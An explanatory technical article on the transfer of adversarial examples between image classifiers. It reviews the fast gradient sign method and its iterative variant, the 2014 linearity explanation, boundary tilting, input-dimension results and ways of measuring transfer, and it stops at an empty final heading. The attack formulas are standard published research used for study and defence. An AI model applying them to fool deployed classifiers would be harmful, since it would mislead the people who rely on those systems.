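# The linearity explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models

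## Background: adversarial examples, attacks and the measurement of transfer

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small perturbation chosen to make a machine learning model misclassify it. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly puts the altered version in another class, often with high confidence. Researchers have found the same weakness in models for speech, text and malware detection, though most of the literature concerns images (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*).

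A perturbation computed on one model often causes an error in another, even when the two differ in architecture (the number, type and arrangement of their layers) and were trained on different data. This is called transfer. The attacker computes the perturbation on the source model and then tries it on the target model. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a system can develop the attack on a substitute model. It is also puzzling, since nobody trained the two models to make the same mistakes. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, proposed that neural networks behave almost linearly and end up resembling the same linear classifier, so a perturbation that causes an error in one tends to cause errors in the others.

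### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, which for an image are the brightness values of its pixels, and computes a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In a linear classifier each class has a weight vector $w$, with one weight per input value, and the score is a constant plus the dot product of weights and input:

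$$w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

A deep network computes its scores through many layers with nonlinear operations in between, so no single weight vector describes it everywhere.

Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss small. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is $J(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class $y$. The less probability the correct class gets, the higher the loss. The loss gradient, $\nabla_x J$, is the vector saying how fast the loss rises as each input value increases while the weights stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the gradients for training, supplies this one too. For a small enough perturbation $\eta$,

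$$J(x+\eta,\,y) \approx J(x,y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x,y)$$

so a perturbation with a positive dot product with the loss gradient raises the loss. How large $\eta$ can grow before the approximation breaks down varies with the model and the input, and a good part of the argument about linearity turns on it.

Most work on this subject measures the size of a perturbation $\eta$ by its max norm, $\|\eta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single input value. Limiting this norm restricts how much each pixel can change but, as Machado and colleagues point out, not how many pixels change. The perturbation size, epsilon or $\epsilon$, is the largest max norm that the attacker may use. Its value depends on the scale of the inputs, so an epsilon of 16 on the usual 0 to 255 scale for pixels is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

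In an invented example, a linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1, 3, -2)$ answers "seven" when $w \cdot x$ is positive and "three" when it is negative. It correctly classifies the input $x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6)$, a seven, with a score of $1.0 - 0.4 + 0.9 - 1.2 = 0.3$. Changing every value by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score gives the perturbation $\eta = (-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$. Since $w \cdot \eta = -0.8$, the score falls to $-0.5$ and the answer becomes "three". The perturbation $(0.1, 0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$ has the same max norm, but its dot product with $w$ is zero, so the score stays at 0.3. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on how its signs line up with the signs of the weights, as well as on its size.

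### The one-step and the iterative attack

The damaging perturbation in the example is the one that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack, produces. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from the linear approximation above. To make $\eta \cdot \nabla_x J$ as large as possible when no element of $\eta$ may exceed epsilon, the attacker gives every element the full size epsilon and the sign of the matching element of the gradient:

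$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The attack needs only one gradient, so it takes very little computation. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within epsilon would raise it more. The method is also exact for logistic regression, the two-class linear classifier in the example. Its loss is curved but depends on the input only through the score, so the perturbation that lowers the correct score most also raises the loss most. For a deep network, the perturbation is a guess based on the slope of the loss at the original input.

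Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single large step with many small ones. Their iterative attack (I-FGSM, which they call the basic iterative method) starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_N,y)\big)\big\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker computes a fresh gradient at each new point. The clipping operation then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than epsilon from its original value or left the 0 to 255 range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and took $\min(\epsilon + 4,\, 1.25\epsilon)$ steps, so 20 steps for an epsilon of 16. They chose the number by rule of thumb, to let the perturbation reach the edge of the permitted range without costing too much computation. They kept most of their experiments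 to an epsilon of 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

On the four-number classifier, the two attacks would end at the same point because the signs of the gradient never change. On a network, their endpoints differ only to the extent that the signs change along the path. The iterative attack follows the source model's curvature, which usually makes it better at fooling that model but doesn't necessarily make the perturbation better at fooling others.

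### Transfer and the pockets explanation

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, a year before the linearity explanation. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, to search for the smallest perturbation that would change a network's answer. According to Goodfellow and colleagues' summary, the search succeeded reliably, and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered images could look identical to the originals. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, even when they had different architectures or had been trained on different subsets of the data.

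The second finding is harder to explain because the training sets have no image in common, which rules out the possibility that the networks share errors because they memorised the same accidents in the same images, as two networks trained on one set might. Transfer also occurs in networks more recent than those of 2013. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested perturbations computed against one ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on other ResNet-18s and on vision transformers, which have a quite different design, and found that transfer persisted but weakened across architectures.

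Before 2014, researchers attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity, perhaps made worse by overfitting. On this view, a deep network's decision function is so contorted that small pockets of wrong answers are scattered through the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues compare these pockets to the rational numbers among the reals, because there is one near every point but a point picked at random almost never lands on one. This view accounted for high accuracy on ordinary test images, which would rarely fall into a pocket. It also accounted for why random noise fools networks far less often than adversarial perturbations do, even when the noise is much larger.

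The pocket explanation has trouble accounting for transfer. If two networks have pockets in unrelated places, a perturbation that moves an image into one of the source's pockets moves it to an arbitrary nearby point for the target. It should therefore do no better against the target than random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues add that models which misclassify the same adversarial example often agree on the wrong class. With ten classes and wrong answers spread evenly over the nine incorrect ones, unrelated errors would agree only about one time in nine.

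Someone who favours the pockets explanation could reply that the task itself determines where the pockets lie. If so, transfer is explained mainly by what both networks have learned about the task, and very little by the contortions of each network. The argument is strong against pockets in unrelated places, but it does not show that networks are linear, since nonlinear functions can also resemble each other. Machado and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no explanation for adversarial images had yet been fully accepted.

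### Two measures of transfer

The measured success of a transfer attack depends on which inputs are counted. The transfer rate considers only the perturbed inputs that fool the source model, and is the share of these that also fool the target model. The raw error rate is the share of all perturbed inputs that the target model misclassifies.

The two can rank a pair of attacks in opposite orders. In the invented counts below, both models classify all 1,000 inputs correctly before the attack.

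| | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Source model wrong | 600 | 1,000 |
| Source and target both wrong | 330 | 450 |
| Target model wrong | 350 | 450 |
| Transfer rate | 330 / 600 = 55% | 450 / 1,000 = 45% |
| Raw error rate | 350 / 1,000 = 35% | 450 / 1,000 = 45% |

The weak attack scores ten points higher than the strong one on transfer rate but ten points lower on raw error rate. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the weak attack fools the source model less often and the transfer rate leaves those failures out of the denominator.

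Real measurements show a milder form of the same effect. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports both measures for several image classifiers at an epsilon of 16. Between two copies of the Inception v3 network with different random starting weights, the one-step attack had a transfer rate of 56% and the iterative attack 46%, but their raw error rates were 52% and 51%, so the one-step attack's lead fell from ten points to one. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the transfer rate describes an attacker who checks each perturbed image against the source model and sends the target only those that fool it, while the raw error rate describes an attacker who perturbs every available image and sends them all.

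Both measures have a weakness when the aim is to explain transfer rather than just carry out an attack. The raw error rate includes mistakes that the perturbation didn't cause. An Inception v3 network misclassifies about 22% of unmodified ImageNet photographs, and those errors can raise the score of an attack that barely transfers. The transfer rate, less obviously, depends on which inputs are counted. The 600 of the 1,000 inputs on which the weak attack succeeds are probably the easier ones, which already lay close to a class boundary in the source model and may well lie close to one in the target. Some of the weak attack's lead could then come from the inputs rather than the perturbations. Comparing the attacks only on inputs where both fool the source would remove much of that doubt.

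Papers define the transfer rate differently, so two that report an "attack success rate" may be measuring different quantities. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, use the name "fooling rate" for the transfer rate, but their list of terms defines it as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, which is the raw measure. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines transfer as a conditional probability, on the grounds that the joint probability that both models fail also depends on the accuracy of the two models and on how well the attack works against the source, which makes comparisons between settings unreliable. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) uses the success rate on the target over all adversarial examples. *What Makes Adversarial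 Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only the manipulated images that the target detector classified correctly before the attack, which removes the target's existing errors but does not require the perturbation to have fooled the source.

### The three claims in the linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that whether a perturbation fools a model depends on its direction, not on whether it lands in a particular pocket of input space. Their explanation combines three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The local linearity claim is that a network's output changes almost linearly along the perturbation. The broad directions claim is that any direction with a large enough positive dot product with the loss gradient will fool the model. The shared linear classifier claim is that networks trained on the same task all resemble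 the linear classifier learned from the same data.

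## The 2014 argument and the objections to its reasoning

### From a dot product to transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the limits of measurement. A digital image usually stores each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference in brightness smaller than 1/255 of the range. If two images differ at every pixel by less than that, a sensible classifier should give them the same label, at least when the classes are well separated. A linear classifier may fail to, because its score adds up the effects of all the tiny changes. A perturbation $\eta$ adds $w \cdot \eta$ to the score, and to raise a linear score the one-step attack sets $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every product $w_i\eta_i$ then equals $\epsilon|w_i|$, nothing cancels, and the score rises by

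$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight and $n$ the number of inputs. (To lower the score, the attacker reverses all the signs.) The max norm of the perturbation is epsilon however many inputs there are, while the change in the score grows with $n$.

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has $n = 784$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, so that the average magnitude $m$ is 0.05, the attack changes the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If the signs of the perturbation are random, most of the products cancel and the typical change is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.25 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.35. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the attack has 28 times the effect. For a linear model, this explains why random noise does so little harm, without assuming that adversarial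 examples lie in pockets of the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", meaning that the model responds to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when the image contains other signals that are much larger.

An epsilon of 0.25 is about 64 times the 1/255 that the argument started with. At 1/255, the score in the example would move by only 0.15. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the larger value for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because its pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the perturbed digits. That is reasonable, but it is a looser standard than the precision of a sensor, and it is less puzzling that a change people can plainly see would alter a model's answer. Their ImageNet example is closer to the original standard, since an epsilon of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the 8-bit image,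 changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network.

Goodfellow and colleagues extend the argument from linear classifiers to deep networks without a derivation, inferring it from how engineers build networks. A ReLU passes positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Engineers choose such units because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. Even sigmoid units, whose response flattens at both ends, train best in the steep, almost straight middle of their range. If networks are this linear, an attack derived for a linear model should also work on them. On MNIST at an epsilon of 0.25, the one-step attack produced an error rate of 99.9% in a softmax classifier (the linear classifier for more than two classes) and 89.4% in a maxout network.

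This success supports the local linearity claim only weakly, because the attack works on any function whose loss is high at the far end of the step, and a curved loss can be high there too. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a deliberately nonlinear model, an RBF network, whose units respond strongly only near a particular point. It still misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 97.6% for the maxout network. When they built deeper models with enough quadratic behaviour to resist the attack, the models fitted even their training data badly. They concluded that there is a tradeoff between ease of training and resistance to perturbation.

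The claim about broad directions follows from the same dot product. Suppose an image in the example has a score 3 above the class boundary. Any perturbation that lowers the score by more than 3 will fool the classifier. The best one lowers it by 9.8, so an attacker could get about a third of the 784 signs wrong and still reach the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues support the claim by plotting one network's scores against epsilon and by observing that rotating an input slightly towards the gradient also produces adversarial examples.

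The claim holds only when the dot product is large enough. Half of all random sign patterns have a positive dot product with the gradient, but their typical effect on the score is 0.35. To lower the score by 3, such a pattern would need an epsilon above 2, but pixel values run from 0 to 1. The harmful directions cover a broader region than a pocket, but they are still a tiny share of all directions.

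For that reason breadth alone doesn't produce transfer. A perturbation computed on the source model fools the target only if it also lines up with the target's weights. Suppose that both models are linear, with weights of ±0.05, and that the signs of their weights agree on a share $p$ of the inputs. The source's perturbation then changes the target's score by

$$\epsilon m n\,(2p - 1)$$

When $p$ is 50%, the expected change is zero and the typical change is 0.35, the same as for random noise. The expected change rises to 0.98 at 55% and 2.9 at 65%. In this model, even a slight resemblance between two classifiers makes a perturbation's effect much larger than that of noise, and the advantage grows with the number of inputs. Linearity and high dimension could therefore help explain transfer, provided that something makes the signs agree.

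Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the linear classifier that networks resemble ends up with about the same weights on different subsets of the data, because learning algorithms generalise. They introduced this shared linear classifier claim to explain why models agree on the same wrong class. To test it, they compared the mistakes of a maxout network with those of a softmax classifier and an RBF network. They then conceded that the claim does not explain "all of the mistakes that generalize across models", but thought that a significant proportion fitted it.

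In its closing summary, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" makes a weaker claim, that different models learn similar functions when trained on the same task. This is easier to believe, but it no longer depends on linearity, because two similar curved functions also have similar gradients.

### Whether the perturbation outgrows the score

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the size of $w \cdot \eta$ matters only relative to the score it has to overturn, $w \cdot x$, which is also a sum of $n$ products. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image grows, both sums grow in proportion to $n$ and their ratio stays constant. With ten times as many inputs, a change of 9.8 against a score of 5 becomes a change of 98 against a score of 50.

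They tested this on the 3s and 7s in MNIST, at the original 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200, filling in the extra pixels by interpolation and adding a little noise to both sets. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. Its error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with a 2-norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Because the large images have 51 times as many pixels, the typical change is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The perturbations are also equally visible, so the extra pixels did not make the classifier easier to attack.

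Whether this holds in general depends on what the extra inputs contain. Copying every pixel of an image into a block of $k$ pixels, with each copy given the original weight, multiplies both $w \cdot x$ and $\epsilon m n$ by $k$. Dividing all the weights by $k$ returns both to their old values. Their ratio stays the same throughout, so the objection is correct in this case.

If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, unrelated to the image, the products $w_i x_i$ mostly cancel and the typical score grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The attacker chooses the signs of the perturbation, so the change in the score still grows in proportion to $n$, and the ratio of the change to the typical score grows as $\sqrt{n}$. With weights of ±0.05, pixels of typical size 0.5 and an epsilon of 0.25, an image of 784 pixels has a typical score of 0.7 and a change of 9.8, a ratio of 14. At 40,000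 pixels the score is 5 and the change is 500, a ratio of 100. The distributions of weights and pixels are the same at both sizes, so the condition that Tanay and Griffin state is not sufficient. The score grows as fast as the change only if the weights also continue to match the image equally well as its size increases.

A trained classifier lies somewhere between the two cases. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives an example of a model that becomes more vulnerable even as its ordinary error goes to zero. The model predicts a quantity from many features, each only weakly correlated with it. The sum of the absolute weights grows as the square root of the number of features, so a fixed epsilon does more damage as features are added. However, the example holds the expected 2-norm of the whole input constant, so the individual features shrink as their number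 rises, and a fixed epsilon becomes larger relative to them. If epsilon shrank at the same rate, the damage would not grow, so the example does little to answer Tanay and Griffin.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, offer a better but still partial reply. They agree that growth in proportion to $n$ is an overestimate, because it ignores how weights depend on the number of inputs. Engineers normally start training from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. The typical weight then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $\epsilon m n$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$. For a single unit with 784 inputs, the typical weight is 1/28 and an attack with an epsilon of 0.25 changes the output by about 7. With 40,000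 inputs, the weight is 1/200 and the change is about 50. The unperturbed output stays roughly the same size, so the change relative to it also grows as $\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as in the case of independent weights.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient grows as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values, for a wide class of fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, whatever the number and arrangement of their layers. The proof assumes the random weights of an untrained network. To test whether the result holds after training, they enlarged the images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. After ordinary training, the sum still grew as $\sqrt{n}$ and the networks trained on larger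 images were easier to fool, though accuracy on unmodified images was the same at every size. Adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples computed against itself, weakened the growth and, when strong enough, removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

Copying pixels is similar to the operation that left Tanay and Griffin's SVM no more vulnerable than before. The outcomes probably differ because there are many directions in which enlarged images never vary. If a pixel has four copies, no training image contains a change that raises two of them and lowers the other two, so nothing in the data penalises a network for responding to such a change. An SVM is trained to keep its weights small, so it gives identical copies equal weights and the change does not affect its output. A deep network may keep some of the random response to the change that it had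 before training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suspect something similar, because they found much larger gradients on test images than on training images.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied these unused directions. They compared the number of inputs with the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. For two-layer ReLU networks, under assumptions about how the data cluster, they proved that the epsilon needed for an attack perpendicular to the data shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two numbers widens. In one experiment they put grey borders around MNIST digits, identical in every image and carrying no information, and the networks became easier to fool as the borders widened. In another they trained networks to tell dogs from churches in images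 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 307,200 while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension stayed near 30, and the networks for larger images were more vulnerable. Haldar and colleagues doubt that leftover initial weights are the main cause, because starting from smaller weights helped only slightly in their simulations.

One could object that the extra inputs in both of these studies are artificial or nearly redundant. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels a side, so the larger versions contained real additional detail. They trained 192 networks, each at a single size, to identify vegetable seeds, dishes of food, or the AI system that had generated a picture. For each network,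 they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Among the most robust networks at each size, this figure fell about 6-fold from the smallest to the largest food pictures, and more than 20-fold for the AI-generated pictures.

The square roots of these figures are typical changes per pixel, which fell by factors of about 2.4 and 4.5. If vulnerability grew exactly as $\sqrt{n}$ and all else stayed equal, the factor would be 6.25. The factors for undefended networks fell both above and below that value. For a standard ResNet-50, the factor was 2.8 on food and 11.5 on generated pictures. The 2014 argument was right that more inputs usually help the attacker, even on real images, but the rate depends heavily on the task and the model.

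This doesn't establish that linearity is the reason. Another line of theory derives adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional space alone. Almost every point in such a space lies near any region that fills a substantial fraction of it, so if the images of a class are spread widely enough, every classifier must have adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes are far too compact for this argument to apply. With their estimates, one such theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, so it gave no information. They leave open whether the effect of image size comes mainly from geometry and the data or from the architecture of the networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute it to the classifiers, arguing that extra resolution should make images easier to classify.

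### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin also argued that linear behaviour is not sufficient for adversarial examples, and they built two classes of images as a counterexample. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels and has random noise in its left half. The right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separates them perfectly, with nearly all of its weight on the right half. An attacker who follows the gradient from an image in the black class to the boundary gets a grey right half, which a person would also place between the classes. Continuing in the same direction turns the right half white, so the image then really belongs to the other class.

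The dot-product argument applies fully to this classifier. The right half has 5,000 pixels, and if each has a weight of 1, an epsilon of 0.25 moves the score by 1,250. But the boundary is 2,500 away, because every pixel that helps the attacker also helps separate the classes. The attacker needs an epsilon of 0.5 at any resolution. Tanay and Griffin admit that the example is very artificial, but it refutes the claim that any linear model with enough inputs must have adversarial examples.

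They propose instead that adversarial examples appear when the boundary between classes lies close to the data. Images of a given kind fill only a thin sheet of the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well on this sheet but tilt so far that it lies close to the images on both sides. A small step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. Random noise seldom crosses it, because in a space with many dimensions noise rarely points towards the boundary.

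Tanay and Griffin measure how far a classifier's boundary leans by comparing it with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean is closer. The nearest-centroid classifier's weight vector points from one class mean to the other. They define the deviation angle $\delta$ as the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the classifier being measured. If that classifier's boundary passes through the midpoint between the two means, and each mean is a distance $D$ from the midpoint, then each mean is $D\cos\delta$ from the boundary. This distance approaches zero as $\delta$ approaches 90°.

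A large tilt need not reduce accuracy, because the boundary can lean along a direction in which the data hardly vary without changing many labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated this for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the second direction changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the class means differ only in the first direction, the same tilt reduces their distance from the boundary to less than a sixth of what it was.

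Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. When they replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, an SVM with proper regularisation (a penalty on large weights) had a deviation angle of about 3°. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, including the pure noise, and the angle rose to 87°. Although this SVM was linear, the perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those for GoogLeNet. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation raised the angle from 4° to 83°, and test accuracy was highest at an intermediate level. Tanay and Griffin distinguish type 1 adversarial examples, which result from tilt that improves accuracy, from type 2, which result from the excess tilt caused by overfitting. Type 0 affects even the nearest-centroid classifier. They conjecture that deep networks are vulnerable to a nonlinear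 version of type 2.

The evidence for deep networks is mostly that the perturbations look alike. One of their own results suggests that overfitting isn't the only cause. Before training an SVM on the digits, they applied whitening, a standard rescaling that gives every direction in the data the same variance. The SVM's test error was 1.5%, lower than with raw pixels, but its deviation angle was about 90° and perturbations of size around $10^{-18}$ could fool it. The model generalised well, and its tilt came from rescaling directions with almost no variance.

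Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, took up the idea and conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance. In a two-dimensional example, a small ReLU network learned a tilted boundary from ordinary training and a less tilted one from adversarial training. Stronger attacks during training reduced the tilt further. On real images, they found that the adversarial examples of adversarially trained networks lay closer to the sheet of natural images, as estimated with a generative model. This agrees with the conjecture, although distance from the sheet is not a direct measure of tilt.

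The tilting account is less opposed to linearity than Tanay and Griffin's criticism suggests, because a tilted boundary can be flat and, as they point out, their explanation needs no nonlinearity. They dispute the claim that linearity and a large number of inputs are enough. The results of Haldar and colleagues connect the two positions, because an uninformative input, such as a pixel in a grey border, adds a direction in which the data don't vary. A boundary can tilt along that direction without reducing accuracy.

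### Which objections reach transfer

The growth of the score, the half-noise images and the effect of image size all concern whether a single classifier has adversarial examples and how small they can be. A classifier can be vulnerable without sharing its weakness with any other. The theorem of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shows this because it covers networks with random weights. If two such networks are initialised independently, each is vulnerable to attacks computed on itself, but their gradients are unrelated. In the earlier example, a perturbation computed on one would move the other's score by about 0.35 instead of 9.8. The theorem therefore helps defend the 2014 explanation of why adversarial examples exist, but it is irrelevant to why they transfer.

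Tanay and Griffin's comparison of perturbations bears on transfer, but only weakly. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are visible and smooth, and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. The one for GoogLeNet on ImageNet is invisible and looks like noise. If networks resembled the linear classifier for their task, we would expect their perturbations to resemble its weights. But the linear classifier was trained on digits and the deep network on photographs, so the difference could come from the images. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same data.

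Tanay and Griffin's analysis of tilting is a stronger objection to the shared linear classifier claim, although they developed it to explain why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues assume that classifiers which generalise well must have similar weights. But on the earlier data with variances of 1 and one millionth, two classifiers whose boundaries lean 81° in opposite directions have weight vectors 162° apart and, by Tanay and Griffin's formula, disagree on only 0.4% of the data. A perturbation that follows one classifier's gradient to lower its score would raise the other's. Classifiers that generalise well must give similar answers on ordinary images, but their weights can still differ in directions where the data hardly vary.

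The tilting account, like the pockets explanation, has difficulty explaining transfer. If the tilt comes from overfitting to accidents of the training set, models trained on separate sets of images should have decision boundaries that tilt in different directions, and their adversarial examples should seldom transfer. Tilting could explain transfer if the boundaries tilted in the same direction, perhaps because the classes differ slightly along directions of low variance and every model learns that difference. The models could then share a sensitivity to that difference whether or not they were close to linear.

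## Mathematical results on when perturbations must transfer

### Two linear classifiers with correlated weights

If two linear classifiers have weights of equal size and differ only in the signs, the effect of a transferred perturbation depends on how many signs agree. Letting the weights vary in size gives a simpler rule. Suppose the source has weights $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and the target $v_1, \dots, v_n$, all from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The two weights on the same input have correlation $r$, and weights on different inputs are independent. Each target weight is then a fraction of the source weight plus an independent remainder:

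$$v_i = r\,u_i + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;z_i$$

where $z_i$ has the same distribution as $u_i$. To raise the source's score, the one-step attack moves input $i$ by $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u_i)$. The target's score changes by

$$\epsilon \sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{sign}(u_i) = r\,\epsilon \sum_i |u_i| + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\epsilon \sum_i z_i\,\mathrm{sign}(u_i)$$

The last sum averages zero, because $z_i$ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the sign of $u_i$. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$, so the average change is $r\,\epsilon n s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. A perturbation computed on the target would change the target's score by $\epsilon\sum_i|v_i|$, which averages $\epsilon n s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. At the same $\epsilon$, the transferred perturbation therefore has $r$ times the average effect of one computed on the target.

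Random signs typically change the score by $\epsilon s\sqrt{n}$, so the transferred perturbation changes it $r\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ times as much. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $n = 3072$ and $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ is about 44. With $r = 0.1$, the transferred perturbation has about 4.4 times the effect of random signs and a tenth of the effect of a direct attack. The remainder term adds a random amount about as large as the effect of random signs. The remainder would have to fall more than four standard deviations below its mean for the score to move in the wrong direction.

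At this correlation, the two classifiers agree on the sign of only 53% of their weights. The signs agree more often where the weights are large, so the effect is larger than 53% agreement would otherwise produce.

A transferred perturbation needs ten times the epsilon to match a direct attack. If the pixels have a typical size of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights are unrelated to the image, the score to overturn is typically $0.5s\sqrt{n}$. A direct attack then reaches the boundary at an epsilon of about 0.011, or 3 on the 0 to 255 scale. The transferred perturbation reaches it at 29, and random signs would need about 128 to produce a change of that size.

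Weakly aligned models can therefore be far more vulnerable to each other's perturbations than to noise, but still far less vulnerable to them than to a direct attack. A high transfer rate is also poor evidence that two models closely resemble each other if epsilon is several times the minimum needed to fool the source model. If epsilon is ten times that minimum, a correlation of 0.1 is enough for transfer.

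The calculation assumes that both models stay linear over the whole step. Linear classifiers always do, but for networks this is a demanding form of the local linearity claim, because the step is ten times as long as the one that would fool the target directly. The result supports the broad directions claim, since a step only slightly aligned with the target's gradient can still fool the target. The calculation takes $r$ as given. For real networks, $r$ has to be measured, and the correlation still needs an explanation, either from the shared linear classifier claim or from some other account.

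### Counting the directions that fool a model

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) made the broad directions claim precise by asking how many mutually perpendicular perturbations within a given 2-norm can fool a model. If the loss is linear and the attacker may use up to $k$ times the length of the shortest perturbation that works, a direction works if its cosine with the gradient is at least $1/k$. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $k^2$ of them can fool the model. A suitable rotation achieves that number if the input has at least $k^2$ dimensions. For example, three times the minimum length allows nine directions.

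Tramèr and colleagues tested fully connected MNIST networks and found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations with a 2-norm of 5 that fooled the source model. On average, 25 of these also fooled a deeper target model. Random combinations of the perturbations, scaled to the same length, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The harmful directions therefore form a connected region, as the 2014 argument predicted. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2, and random combinations fooled the source 80% of the time and the target 63% of the time. Even 44 directions span a small part of the 784-dimensional input space.

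They also measured the distance from test images to each model's decision boundary. Along the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and another network's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. The gap was 0.63 when the other network had been adversarially trained. A perturbation of length 5 crosses all of these boundaries, which is enough to explain why it transfers. If the two undefended networks are equally easy to fool directly and the other network's boundary is farther from the image than the source's, the linear calculation would put their alignment at about 0.8, far above the 0.1 in the example.

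Another of their experiments shows how much transfer depends on this overshoot. They restricted the search to the region around each image where the source network is exactly linear. The search succeeded against the source on 93% of images, but only 17% of the resulting perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for a single step along the gradient. The linear explanation could still account for this result, because perturbations confined to one linear region are probably short, and short perturbations would transfer badly between two imperfectly aligned models even if both were perfectly linear.

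### A perturbation computed from the data alone

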